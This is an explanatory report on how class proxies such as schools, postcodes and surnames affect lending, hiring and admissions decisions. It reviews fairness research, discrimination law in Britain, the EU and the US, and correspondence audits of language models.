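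Kim and Kim (2025) had some data on class but tested other attributes in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*. They tested disability with records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, although those records include how deprived each student's area is. Their records from two Portuguese schools include parents' jobs and education, but there they tested gender.

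For mathematics at the Portuguese schools, the distance between the predictions for boys and girls was 0.73 with gender in the model and 0.74 without it. A model that used only variables unaffected by gender reduced the distance to 0.12. At the Open University, deleting disability reduced the distance between the predictions for disabled and non-disabled students from 0.072 to 0.034, and the causal method made almost no further difference. These distances compare whole groups, so they are closer to tests of demographic parity than of what would have happened to each student. The mathematics data also cover only 395 pupils.

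Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025) study economic status in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, but their method isn't causal. They used a dataset of American incomes and counted the 5% of people with the largest capital gains as privileged. They trained a model to predict high incomes at similar rates for men and women in the same occupation. The model predicted a high income for 90% of privileged men and 86% of privileged women, compared with 24% of less privileged men and 22% of less privileged women. Among less privileged people who worked longer hours than average, the figures were still only 37% and 35%.

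Roy and colleagues treat the gap as evidence of unfair privilege. But the model was predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, and people with large capital gains may be more likely to earn that much. Their proposed definition would require the less privileged to receive favourable predictions at the overall rate, with extra weight for effort. They use working hours to measure effort, though they say a policymaker could choose another measure. A causal analysis would also have to account for any effect of class on working hours, since someone with children and no money for childcare may be unable to work longer.

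## When is using a class proxy wrong or unlawful?

Suppose 10% of the graduates of a poor college default on their loans, compared with 5% of other graduates, and a lender charges the college's graduates more interest. Most of these graduates grew up poor, so the college works as a proxy for class. The lender's figures are correct, and nobody at the lender set out to penalise the poor.

If the lender has no other costs and defaulters repay nothing, it breaks even on a one-year loan of $10,000 by charging these graduates $1,111 in interest and everyone else $526. So 90 of every 100 graduates of the college will repay in full and still pay $585 more than if they had studied elsewhere.

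### Is accuracy a good enough reason?

The simplest defence of the lender is that it can't tell the 90 from the other ten. All prediction relies on what happened to similar people. A borrower with a missed payment on file also pays more because of what other people with missed payments later did. One reply is that a borrower with a missed payment missed it herself, but she had no part in her classmates' defaults.

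Charging everyone the same price would also cost some borrowers money. If the two groups have equal numbers of borrowers, the single break-even price is $811, which saves each of the poor college's graduates $300 and costs each of the others $285. Some of those who pay more also grew up poor. If only one lender stopped using the variable, its rivals could offer these borrowers loans at $526. That lender would lose most of them and have to raise its price towards $1,111 for the borrowers who stayed.

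These drawbacks are real, but accuracy isn't always enough to justify using a proxy. Hellman points out that race and sex help predict things that banks and employers reasonably care about, and that the law restricts their use anyway. Someone who defends the lender on accuracy alone would have to either accept prices based on race whenever the statistics supported them or explain why class is different.

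### What makes a proxy objectionable?

Hellman argues that people who ask whether a variable is a proxy are usually asking a moral question, such as whether a lender's decision based on zip code should face the same scrutiny as one based on race. If zip code is a proxy in this sense, the lender needs a very good justification for using it, as it would for using race, but that doesn't settle whether using it is wrong.

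The answer depends on why race deserves special protection. In Hellman's view, treating people differently because of their race or sex is more likely to demean them than doing so because of, say, the first letter of their surname. A variable is therefore a proxy in the relevant sense if the protected trait helps cause the decision through that variable and using it demeans people in a similar way.

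She applies this to a hiring system that marks down graduates of Wellesley, an American women's college. Because Wellesley is widely known to be a women's college, excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Zip codes in lending are a less clear case, but she thinks they plausibly count as a proxy for race because people remember that lenders once refused loans to Black neighbourhoods.

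This test is harder to apply to the poor college. If the public knows the college as the place where poor students go, a surcharge for its graduates might well imply that people like them can't be trusted with money. If hardly anyone has heard of it, and its name is one of 500 inputs to a model, it is less clear that the surcharge implies anything. The graduates would pay the same $585 either way, which suggests that insult can't be the whole objection.

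Her earlier essays offer an objection that depends less on what people think of the college. She argues that a decision compounds an injustice when someone has suffered a wrong, the wrong has left them with some trait, and a decision-maker treats them worse because of that trait. The decision-maker need not have caused the original wrong or meant any harm. A strong enough reason on the other side can outweigh the duty to avoid compounding injustice.

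On this view, the reason for the defaults matters.

- If the graduates default because employers turn away people with working-class accents, the lender adds a second penalty to the first.
- If they default because the state gave them bad schools and their parents had no savings to lend them, the same is true for anyone who thinks those conditions unjust.
- If they default because the college mostly trains actors, who knew that their incomes would be irregular, there may be no earlier injustice to compound.

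The lender's data would look the same in all three cases.

This argument may rule out too much. Income and savings also reflect past injustice for many people, and a lender that ignored both would make loans that its customers couldn't repay. A defender can reply that the duty is only one consideration, but that leaves open how much accuracy a lender should give up.

The surcharge is hard to defend if the lender could predict repayment nearly as well from each borrower's own record, because it would add to a disadvantage for little benefit. It is easier to defend for new graduates with no record, although someone might reasonably ask why those 90 borrowers should bear the cost instead of all borrowers or the taxpayer.

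Hellman also describes the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's historical account, in which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does, even if it doesn't correlate with the protected trait today. This account suits places that officials once segregated by race. Applying it to class would require deciding whether ordinary inheritance of wealth counts as discrimination, which people disagree about for reasons unrelated to lending.

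### Britain: no protection for class, and a duty on public bodies

Britain's main discrimination law, the *Equality Act 2010*, protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but not class. A British lender or employer can therefore openly prefer people from rich families, unless the preference also harms a protected group.

Such a challenge is usually brought as an indirect discrimination claim. A rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. If the poor college's students were disproportionately Black, a Black graduate could challenge the surcharge as indirect race discrimination. A White classmate who paid the same surcharge for the same reason could not bring such a claim based on class.

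The Act does deal with class in its first section, the socio-economic duty. This requires certain public authorities, when making strategic decisions, to consider how to reduce the unequal outcomes that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty took effect in Scotland in April 2018 and in Wales in March 2021.

The socio-economic duty is still not in force in England. Reeves (2026), in *Law Officers*, an answer to a parliamentary question, confirmed this in February and said the duty would eventually bind government ministers. In April, Smith (2026), in *Public Sector*, another ministerial answer, said the government was drafting guidance in preparation. In September, the Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Time to end class squeamishness* (2026) announced plans to close the Social Mobility Commission and a new Class Unit that would have the duty among its early priorities. In October,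 Firth (2026), in *Labour has a chance to make the socio-economic duty mean something*, noted that England was still waiting sixteen years after the Act passed.

The duty wouldn't help the graduate even where it applies, because it covers strategic decisions by public authorities, not individual decisions or private lenders. The authority only has to consider the effect on poorer people, and the Act gives nobody a private claim for damages if it fails to do so.

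The duty can still lead an organisation to notice a class proxy. Firth, who campaigns for the duty, describes how Merseyside's fire service adopted it voluntarily in 2021 and reviewed its recruitment. The service had required applicants to hold a driving licence, which poorer people are less likely to have. It dropped the requirement and offered to help pay for the licences of successful applicants from 20 deprived areas. The change brought in 195 extra applications in 2022, and 48% of them came from the most deprived tenth of areas. These figures are only a rough sign of success, because they cover applications rather than jobs and some people in deprived areas aren't poor.

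The licence rule was also an easy case, because the service could teach recruits to drive. A requirement for good grades in physics might screen out just as many low-income applicants, and an employer couldn't teach them the physics in a few weeks.

### Job adverts on LinkedIn

A class proxy can affect who hears about a job as well as who gets it. Advertisers on LinkedIn can choose their audience by seemingly neutral attributes, such as current employer, education and group membership. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by an official of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, says these can act as hidden proxies for protected characteristics. The Commission has examined LinkedIn's targeting tools and made recommendations for platforms that offer such tools. Its concerns include whether the tools steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men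 towards better-paid technical ones, and whether platforms test for this.

The law is clearest when an advertiser selects people by a protected characteristic itself. REC's *targeted online advertising*, guidance from a trade body for British recruiters, warns that showing a job advert to men because most past recruits were men would probably be direct discrimination. One exception is positive action, which lets organisations take some steps to help disadvantaged groups.

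An employer that shows its advert only to Oxford graduates is in a much safer position. Oxford takes many students from fee-paying schools, so the advert will reach a richer audience than graduates as a whole. But to challenge this, a graduate of another university would have to show that the targeting disadvantaged, for example, her ethnic group. She would first have to find out that the advert existed, which is difficult because the employer never rejected her.

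EU data protection law has a similar gap, because its list of sensitive personal data includes health, religion and political opinions but not class. EDRi's *Privacy win* describes how campaigners tested whether they could aim an advert at members of LinkedIn groups for breast cancer survivors, Jewish professionals and supporters of a Dutch political party. LinkedIn limited this kind of targeting after the campaigners complained under EU law. The same complaint wouldn't cover targeting a group for former pupils of an expensive school, even though membership would reveal a good deal about a person's class.

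### Europe: social origin and property

On paper, European law goes further than British law. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and birth. But the Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when implementing EU law. The EU directives that require countries to prohibit discrimination by private employers and lenders cover race and sex, and in employment also religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not social origin or property.

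Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also binds the United Kingdom, lists social origin, property and birth too. It applies only where another Convention right is at stake, such as the right to education or to peaceful enjoyment of possessions. In 1999, for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that France had discriminated by letting large landowners, but not small ones, keep hunters off their land. The Convention includes no right to a cheap loan, so the graduate would struggle to bring a claim.

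Some countries go beyond these minimum rules. French law bans discrimination based on where a person lives or on vulnerability resulting from their economic situation. The ban on residence discrimination directly covers a common proxy for class, so a claimant need not prove that her postcode reveals her class.

Where EU law does protect a trait, using a proxy for it can count as direct discrimination, which organisations can almost never justify. In the leading case, *Dekker*, the EU's highest court held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was sex discrimination. The employer's motive didn't matter, because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex.

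Weerts and colleagues turn Tschantz's two elements, capacity and use, into a test for finding similar cases inside an algorithm. The claimant would show that the model contains a criterion inextricably linked to the protected trait, and that the model treated her worse by applying it. They present the test as a guide to the clearest cases, so an algorithm that doesn't meet these conditions could still break the law in some other way.

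The test would probably catch few class proxies, even if the directives covered social origin. Even the link between a fee-paying school and a person's background is far from inextricable. A school filter looks more like indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify. A combination of inputs might have a much stronger link to class than any single input, and Weerts and colleagues note that developers may not realise when a combination reveals a protected trait. But it's unclear how close to certain a court would require the link to be.

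### The United States: class as evidence of race

US federal lending law protects people who receive public assistance, but it doesn't protect the poor as a group. The graduate of the poor college would therefore have to base her complaint on race or another protected trait.

She could argue that the surcharge has a disparate impact. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes lending rules under which a neutral policy that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate business need that the lender can't meet in a less harmful way. Avoiding defaults is such a need. The court would then have to decide whether some other model could predict defaults as well without using the college as an input.

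The lender could use class to defend itself against an accusation of race discrimination. Hellman considers a bank whose algorithm uses zip codes and so excludes many Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code would still predict repayment if the bank controlled for race, because it also tracks wealth and income. On Hellman's reading of Prince and Schwarcz, zip code is therefore not a proxy for race. The lender could make the same argument about the college, in effect showing that it discriminates by class. This wouldn't defeat a disparate impact claim, which depends on the surcharge's effects and the available alternatives, but it would make the surcharge look less like a disguised use of race.

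The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping the disparate-impact test from its credit rules.

States can still act under their own laws. Massachusetts reached its settlement with the student lender Earnest three months after the president's order. New York instead bans car insurers from using specific variables (education, occupation and ZIP codes) to set prices, so a driver there doesn't have to prove anything about race or class.

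### A cap on proxy power

Where the disparate-impact test survives, courts need a way to compare one model with another. Fagan proposes that they look at "proxy power", meaning how much of an outcome such as repayment a protected trait indirectly explains through a model. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one with less proxy power. One way he suggests of measuring it is

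proxy power = *R*²(inputs and race) − *R*²(inputs alone)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in repayment that a model explains. If a lender's inputs explain 65% of the variation and adding race raises this to 70%, the proxy power is 5%.

Because such measurements are imprecise, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could eventually set a cap, perhaps at 5%. A court would ignore differences between models below the cap, and a lender could stop searching once it found a model that met it. He would still require the people who sue to find a better model. They and the lender would each build a model and test it on data that neither had seen. A single borrower couldn't afford this, but Fagan thinks class actions or a philanthropist might pay for it.

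A fixed cap could help with disputes like the one between Upstart and its monitor, who never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up. But the formula has a serious flaw, as one of Fagan's own examples shows. He imagines a bank that predicts default perfectly from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both work only because they reveal who is divorced, and lenders may not discriminate by marital status. Since the two inputs already explain 100% of the variation, adding marital status can't raise the figure, and the formula gives the model a proxy power of zero even though both its inputs are proxies.

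The formula measures what race would add to the inputs, and race adds nothing if the inputs already include a perfect proxy for it. A lender could therefore satisfy the cap by choosing better proxies. Fagan warns that the measure doesn't suit every case and mentions another, which multiplies an input's correlation with the trait by its importance to the prediction. That measure would identify the surnames as proxies, as would the search that Yeom and colleagues use on linear models. A cap may be a sound idea, but a legislature that adopted it would need one of these other measures.

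### Proxies that help

Many institutions use class proxies to help poorer people. Some English universities, for example, accept lower grades from applicants in deprived postcodes. Anyone who objects to every use of a class proxy would have to object to this policy as well as to the lender treating people differently because of where they studied.

According to the argument about compounding injustice, the two might differ because the surcharge adds to an earlier disadvantage, while the lower offer partly makes up for one. The lower offer may also make selection more accurate, because a postcode can help a university allow for grades that poor schooling has held down.

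When universities use postcodes to identify disadvantaged applicants, some of the benefit goes to families who don't need it, because a postcode is often a poor guide to an individual's circumstances. A poor applicant from a richer area may lose her place to someone from one of those families. Universities can reduce the problem by also using free school meals as an indicator.

British law doesn't protect class, so a university needs no special permission to favour poor applicants. It would have to justify the policy only if the policy put some protected group at a disadvantage.

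In the United States, the legal risk comes from the link between class and race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions. Universities may still prefer applicants who are poor or whose parents didn't go to college, even though both traits correlate with race. But the Court also warned universities against using indirect means to do what it had prohibited. The dispute now is whether they may adopt a preference for disadvantaged applicants partly to admit more Black and Latino students.

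The Justice Department has taken a strict view. Hellman quotes its July 2025 guidance for organisations that receive federal funds, which treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an organisation designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Its examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The guidance can't change the law, but it shows universities what the department may investigate.

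On that view, two universities could have the same preference for first-generation students and admit the same people, but only one would break the law, because its officials had hoped to increase racial diversity. Hellman rejects this result because she thinks discrimination depends on what causes a decision, and she gives no special weight to the decision-maker's reasons. She also thinks a preference for first-generation students is much less likely than a racial preference to demean anyone, so she wouldn't treat it as a proxy for race in the sense that matters.

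Her argument is about how to understand discrimination, and a court might not accept it. The Supreme Court has long held that discrimination must be intentional to be unconstitutional, and the department can say it is applying the same principle to policies that help minorities. However, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for pupils from each local middle school, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

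A court might also infer a university's intentions from its data. In Fagan's example, a college's model uses applicants' high schools, and 20% of applicants come from schools so segregated that the school's name reveals their race. The example is plausible, since a government report he cites found that 14% of American pupils attend schools where almost everyone is of the same race or ethnicity. Fagan thinks a court could find that the college is knowingly using race if it knows what the names reveal and keeps the variable even though grades and test scores would serve its purpose equally well. A college that instead used the share of pupils on free meals at each school would at least have a clear explanation based on poverty.

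The uncertainty has already affected the tools that universities use. In September 2025 the College Board, which runs the SAT, withdrew Landscape, a service that gave admissions officers information about each applicant's high school and neighbourhood, including local incomes. Landscape contained no data on applicants' race. The College Board cited changes in federal and state policy on demographic and geographic information. Universities can still gather this school and neighbourhood data themselves, but those that don't will find it harder to tell whether an SAT score of 1,300 is ordinary or rare at an applicant's school.

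## Do language models judge people by their school or surname?

An employer with no model of its own can paste a CV into a general-purpose language model and ask for a score out of ten. The score can depend on the applicant's class even if the CV never mentions it, because the model has learned from its training text which schools, surnames and hobbies are associated with wealth. The effect on decisions has varied between experiments. Elite surnames hardly changed the scores of applicants with detailed records, but startup founders with elite degrees received more money, and poor college applicants did better if their forms stated that they were poor.

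### A model without columns

A lender's own model learns from a fixed list of inputs in the lender's records. A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, books and other text, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. Its associations between class and merit therefore come from outside the organisation that uses it. An employer whose past promotions were fair could still get scores that favour Harvard graduates, because people write about so many successful ones.

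An employer can't remove class cues from a CV by deleting a column, because they can appear anywhere in the text. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests language models on anonymised CVs that still contain clues to the applicant's ethnicity. One applicant speaks Tamil, played the veena in an Indian orchestra and sings at temple prayer sessions. Removing the name from that CV does little to hide the applicant's ethnicity. Class is just as hard to hide on the CV of someone who skis and spent a summer working at a family friend's bank.

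Researchers mostly study these models with correspondence audits, which submit cases that differ in only one cue and compare the decisions. Rivera and Tilcsik used this method to test the effect of listing polo and sailing on law students' applications to law firms. Language models are much easier to audit than law firms, because a researcher can send the same CV thousands of times to a model that handles each request with no record of earlier ones.

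### Elite surnames in Chile

Chile is a good place to test the effect of surnames. Earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago found that high-status surnames form a distinct cluster, concentrated in elite neighbourhoods. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared ten elite surnames with ten common and ten rare ones, using 8,256 responses from eight models.

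Abdullah X measured the models' associations with surnames separately from the effect of surnames on their decisions. To test associations, it gave each model only a surname and had it divide 100 points between more and less prestigious universities, then between types of secondary school. To test decisions, it had the models score 192 fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant's file contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the models scored it with no name, with an elite surname and with a common one.

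The table compares elite surnames with common ones. The decision effect is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so an effect of 0.03 means an elite surname raised the score by 3% of a standard deviation.

| Model | Extra points for high-status schools and universities | Effect on decisions | Effect above 0.10 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 | Yes |
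| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 0.00 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.03 | No |

Every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, seven of the eight, gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. Rarity might explain some of this difference, since elite surnames tend to be unusual, but it can't explain all of it, because all eight models gave elite surnames more points than rare ones.

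The last column matters because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. Before running the main tests, Abdullah X set 0.10 standard deviations as the largest effect too small to matter, then checked whether the data ruled out anything bigger in either direction. The data did so for five models. The results for the two GPT models were too variable to tell, though neither model showed a detectable advantage for elite surnames. Llama 4 Maverick showed a small advantage, about 0.15 points, which is right at the limit.

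Strong associations did not come with large effects on decisions. The correlation between the two across the eight models was 0.20, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which rules out very little. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. This is weaker evidence of no link than it appears, because nearly all of the decision effects were close to zero, which left little for the associations to predict.

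A model can hold a stereotype, and even state it, without applying it to a particular decision. When Abdullah X allowed the models to answer that a surname was not enough information to judge status, Claude and Gemini still inferred status from every elite surname, while DeepSeek, Qwen and the two GPT models always declined to. Yet Claude and Gemini scored applicants with elite and common surnames almost identically.

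One likely reason is that most of the tests gave the models explicit weights for the four kinds of evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the score. Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the scores those weights imply, which suggests it was more or less doing arithmetic. Abdullah X also tested a version without the weights, and again no difference between elite and common surnames survived correction for the number of tests. The project did not run its planned checks on repeat runs and English-language prompts because it had spent $7.10, and its rules cancelled those checks if spending exceeded $6.75.

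### When there is little else to go on

A surname affects a language model's ratings more when the model has no other information about the person. In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 600 surnames from the United States and Thailand and asked it to rate people with those names from 0 to 10. Given only a surname, the model rated people with "legacy" Thai names, such as names granted by a king, 0.66 points more intelligent than people with common names. When everyone was also described as having weak qualifications, the difference shrank to 0.09 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. When everyone had strong qualifications, legacy names no longer predicted the rating.

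The surnames alone also affected some recommendations. Legacy names raised Thai candidates' scores for executive jobs by 0.14 points, but in the United States they lowered candidates' scores for entry-level jobs by 0.57 points. The model seems to have matched the candidate's social rank to the rank of the job.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar matching for race. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four older models based on Llama. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and people with White names for supervisory jobs. The models also took an association test in which they paired words with groups, and the results helped predict their choices.

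The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Chilean one. Bai and colleagues studied race, gender, religion and health, but not class. Their models made up short profiles of two people and then decided who should get which job, so the candidates differed in little besides their group. The candidates in the Chilean test differed in four kinds of evidence. An association is probably most likely to affect a decision when the file contains little information, as it often does for an 18-year-old with no work experience.

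### Founders from elite universities

Language models respond more to a person's university than to their surname, at least when deciding whether to invest in a startup. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five companies whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same, while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

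Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again that October. The tests used 248,400 requests in total, including some for other pitches. Founders from the elite universities received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. The table gives the results for 2026. The effect size is the difference between the average amounts for elite and other founders, divided by the standard deviation.

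| Model | Effect size, September | Effect size, October | Average extra for elite founders, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | €36,709 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | €75,055 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (3.8 in October) | 0.41 | 0.61 | €21,051 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 | €19,691 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | €12,966 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | €24,987 |

The effect sizes for the 2025 models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 2411) were between 0.23 and 0.47. If the amounts followed bell curves, an effect size of 0.17 would mean that a randomly chosen elite founder received more than a randomly chosen other founder about 55% of the time, and an effect size of 0.88 would mean about 73% of the time. These percentages are rough because the models tended to choose from a small set of amounts.

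For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most of the difference came from whether it invested at all. It funded about 91% of elite founders and 57% of the others. Among the founders it funded, the elite ones received only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the size of the investments would have missed most of the advantage.

Facchini tested six models on pitches for six kinds of business, and elite founders had a statistically clear advantage in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the advantage varied between models and over time, which raises the question of how long such an audit stays valid.

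*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) found that a candidate's university affected scores, while English, Latino and Arabic names made no significant difference. The paper argues that this is because developers have worked to stop models discriminating by name but haven't trained them to ignore universities such as Harvard. None of these studies compared the same model before and after such training, so they can't confirm this explanation. Facchini's models also gave more money to women than to men in all 16 runs, so training had not stopped names and pronouns from affecting their output.

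### Evidence of ability or a sign of class?

The simplest defence of the models is that a Harvard degree is evidence of a founder's ability as well as class, because admission requires good grades. Facchini's experiment can't separate the two, since swapping Utah for Harvard changes the evidence of both, and Facchini accepts that the premium might be economically justified.

Even if it is, the models could have the size wrong. The experiment can't show whether a Harvard founder is worth an extra €13,000 or €75,000, because the startups are fictional and have no actual returns. But the range suggests that the models aren't all tracking the same fact about founders.

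An experimenter could learn more by adding other evidence of ability. If a founder has already built and sold a company, her university reveals much less about her talent but nearly as much about her parents. If the premium for her university disappeared once the model had this evidence, it would look like a guess about ability, but it would be harder to defend if it remained.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache ran a similar test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The models scored candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans and other opportunities on a ten-point scale. Some candidates had attended MIT and others the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, and each had published either in *Nature* or in an obscure journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits.

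| University | Published in *Nature* | Published in the obscure journal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.53 |

On average, the journal mattered 5.7 times as much as the university, and an article in *Nature* reduced the gap between the universities by about 70%. The smaller gap would make sense if the models were using the university partly as a substitute for better evidence. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache point out that it could also be a ceiling effect, because MIT candidates with a *Nature* article were already near the top of the range the models use.

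MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so the same two researchers ran another experiment that added the prestigious National Autonomous University of Mexico and the less prestigious Framingham State University in Massachusetts. Prestige raised scores by 0.19 points on average, and being in the United States raised them by 0.13. The direct comparison between the Mexican university and Framingham State showed no clear difference. These effects are small on a ten-point scale. Prestige also isn't the same as class, since a famous public university with low fees may have many poor students.

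### The same paper from a different university

Judging people by their institution is harder to defend in peer review, because the reviewer has the finished work. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten articles from a leading science journal, altered so that the model no longer recognised their real authors. They attributed each article to invented researchers at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states, and asked the model to assess it as an editor and as a reviewer.

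Affiliation with the little-known universities lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the reviewer's recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2% of papers, although this difference is less certain because the researchers ran many tests. Race and gender had smaller effects overall, but the rate of recommended rejections for women, relative to men, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the little-known universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

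Howell and colleagues argue that this is bias, because the affiliation carries no information about a paper when the text is identical. That is true in their experiment, where they assigned affiliations at random. But readers of real papers can't check everything from the text, such as whether the laboratory kept its samples clean, and a university's reputation might be weak evidence about that. The experiment shows that the model used the affiliation, but not that a reviewer who did so with real papers would be less accurate.

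Still, the pattern across subjects counts against the laboratory defence. If that defence were right, affiliation should matter most in biology, where research needs expensive equipment, and less in the social sciences, where readers can more often check the data and reasoning. But the editor's penalty for little-known universities was largest in the social sciences (1.7%), followed by biology (1.1%) and the physical sciences (0.5%).

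Some models cite affiliation as a reason when they write reviews. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Gemini occasionally listed an affiliation as a concern, and in one review it took the University of Lagos as a hint of "potential resource constraints". Another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". A few reviews instead gave a lesser-known university the benefit of the doubt. These comments are suggestive at best, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its score.

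#### What a model expects of a Harvard professor

Howell and colleagues also asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent 8,000 academic CVs from a name, a field and a university. It gave researchers at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and made them far more likely to have tenure, a permanent post. Tenure is actually more common at American universities that do less research. A reviewer with these expectations would exaggerate the gap in publications and citations and be wrong about where tenure is more common.

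The CVs are another case of a strong association with little effect on decisions. Of the invented women, 31% had tenure, compared with 55% of the invented men, a much wider gap than the real one of 41% to 54%. Yet the average effect of an author's gender on the reviews was 0.3% or less. Prestige appeared strongly in the CVs and did affect the reviews. But different models produced the CVs and the reviews, so the CVs can't show that expectations about prestige caused the review scores.

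### When an application states that someone is poor

With each of these cues, the model has to infer class. College applications in the United States can indicate it more directly. They show whether an applicant qualifies for a fee waiver, which depends on low income, and whether she would be in the first generation of her family to attend college.

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 artificial applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances were related roughly as they are among real applicants. Four small open models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) then decided whether to admit them to 60 colleges. Llama rejected almost everybody when it had to answer in one word, so the main comparisons use the other three models.

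Those three models strongly favoured applicants who stated a disadvantage. In the main version of the test, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.9 and 5.9, after adjusting for academic performance and the other facts in the file. A waiver would therefore raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. Being a first-generation student also helped a good deal. In a version of the test that gave the exact acceptance rate, Gemma 2 admitted to the most selective colleges 27% of applicants who had the strongest records and were in the lowest fifth by socioeconomic status, more than four times its rate for applicants with similarly strong records in the highest fifth.

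Indirect cues had a small effect in the opposite direction, with the models preferring applicants from private schools and richer ZIP codes. When ZIP codes were divided into fifths by income, each step up raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, so moving from the poorest fifth to the richest raised them by about 13% to 36%. For the applicant with a 20% chance, that move would raise it to between 22% and 25%. The same model could therefore raise an applicant's chance because she is poor and lower it slightly because she lives in a poor area.

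People who write about admissions often say that a first-generation student with good grades has overcome something, and a model trained on such text can repeat that reasoning. A ZIP code comes with no such argument, and a small model may not have learned which ZIP codes are rich. When Nghiem and colleagues asked the models to explain their decisions, 67% of the explanations mentioned first-generation status and 44% mentioned fee waivers, but only 5% mentioned ZIP codes. The models also tended to penalize applicants who had no disadvantage to report.

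The weak effect of ZIP codes may partly reflect how the test was set up. The prompt instructed the models to use only information stated in the application and not to infer missing details, which is more or less an instruction to ignore proxies. The applications also included the fee waiver and first-generation status, so the ZIP code added little information about class. The models might have treated it quite differently in a file with no direct information about class.

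### Need, merit and competition

The purpose of a decision also affects whether poverty counts for or against someone. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives requests from people in different countries for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requests from the Global South, especially from low-income countries. When the two countries being compared had equal incomes, the preference was weak or absent.

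No request mentioned poverty, so these three models must have inferred need from the name of a country. Models can therefore respond to disadvantage that isn't stated directly. Need is a much more obvious reason to send someone an article than to invest in their company, since a researcher at a rich university can probably get the article from the library.

The two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North whatever the countries' incomes. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that they may have had less safety training or learned from more Western-slanted text, but the large and small models differ in too many ways to know whether either explanation is right. Size alone can't explain every preference of this kind, because the models that favoured poor college applicants were also small.

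These preferences appeared only when two people were competing. In a pilot study, each model received one request at a time and approved all of them, whichever country they came from. An audit that tested only single requests would therefore have missed the preferences.

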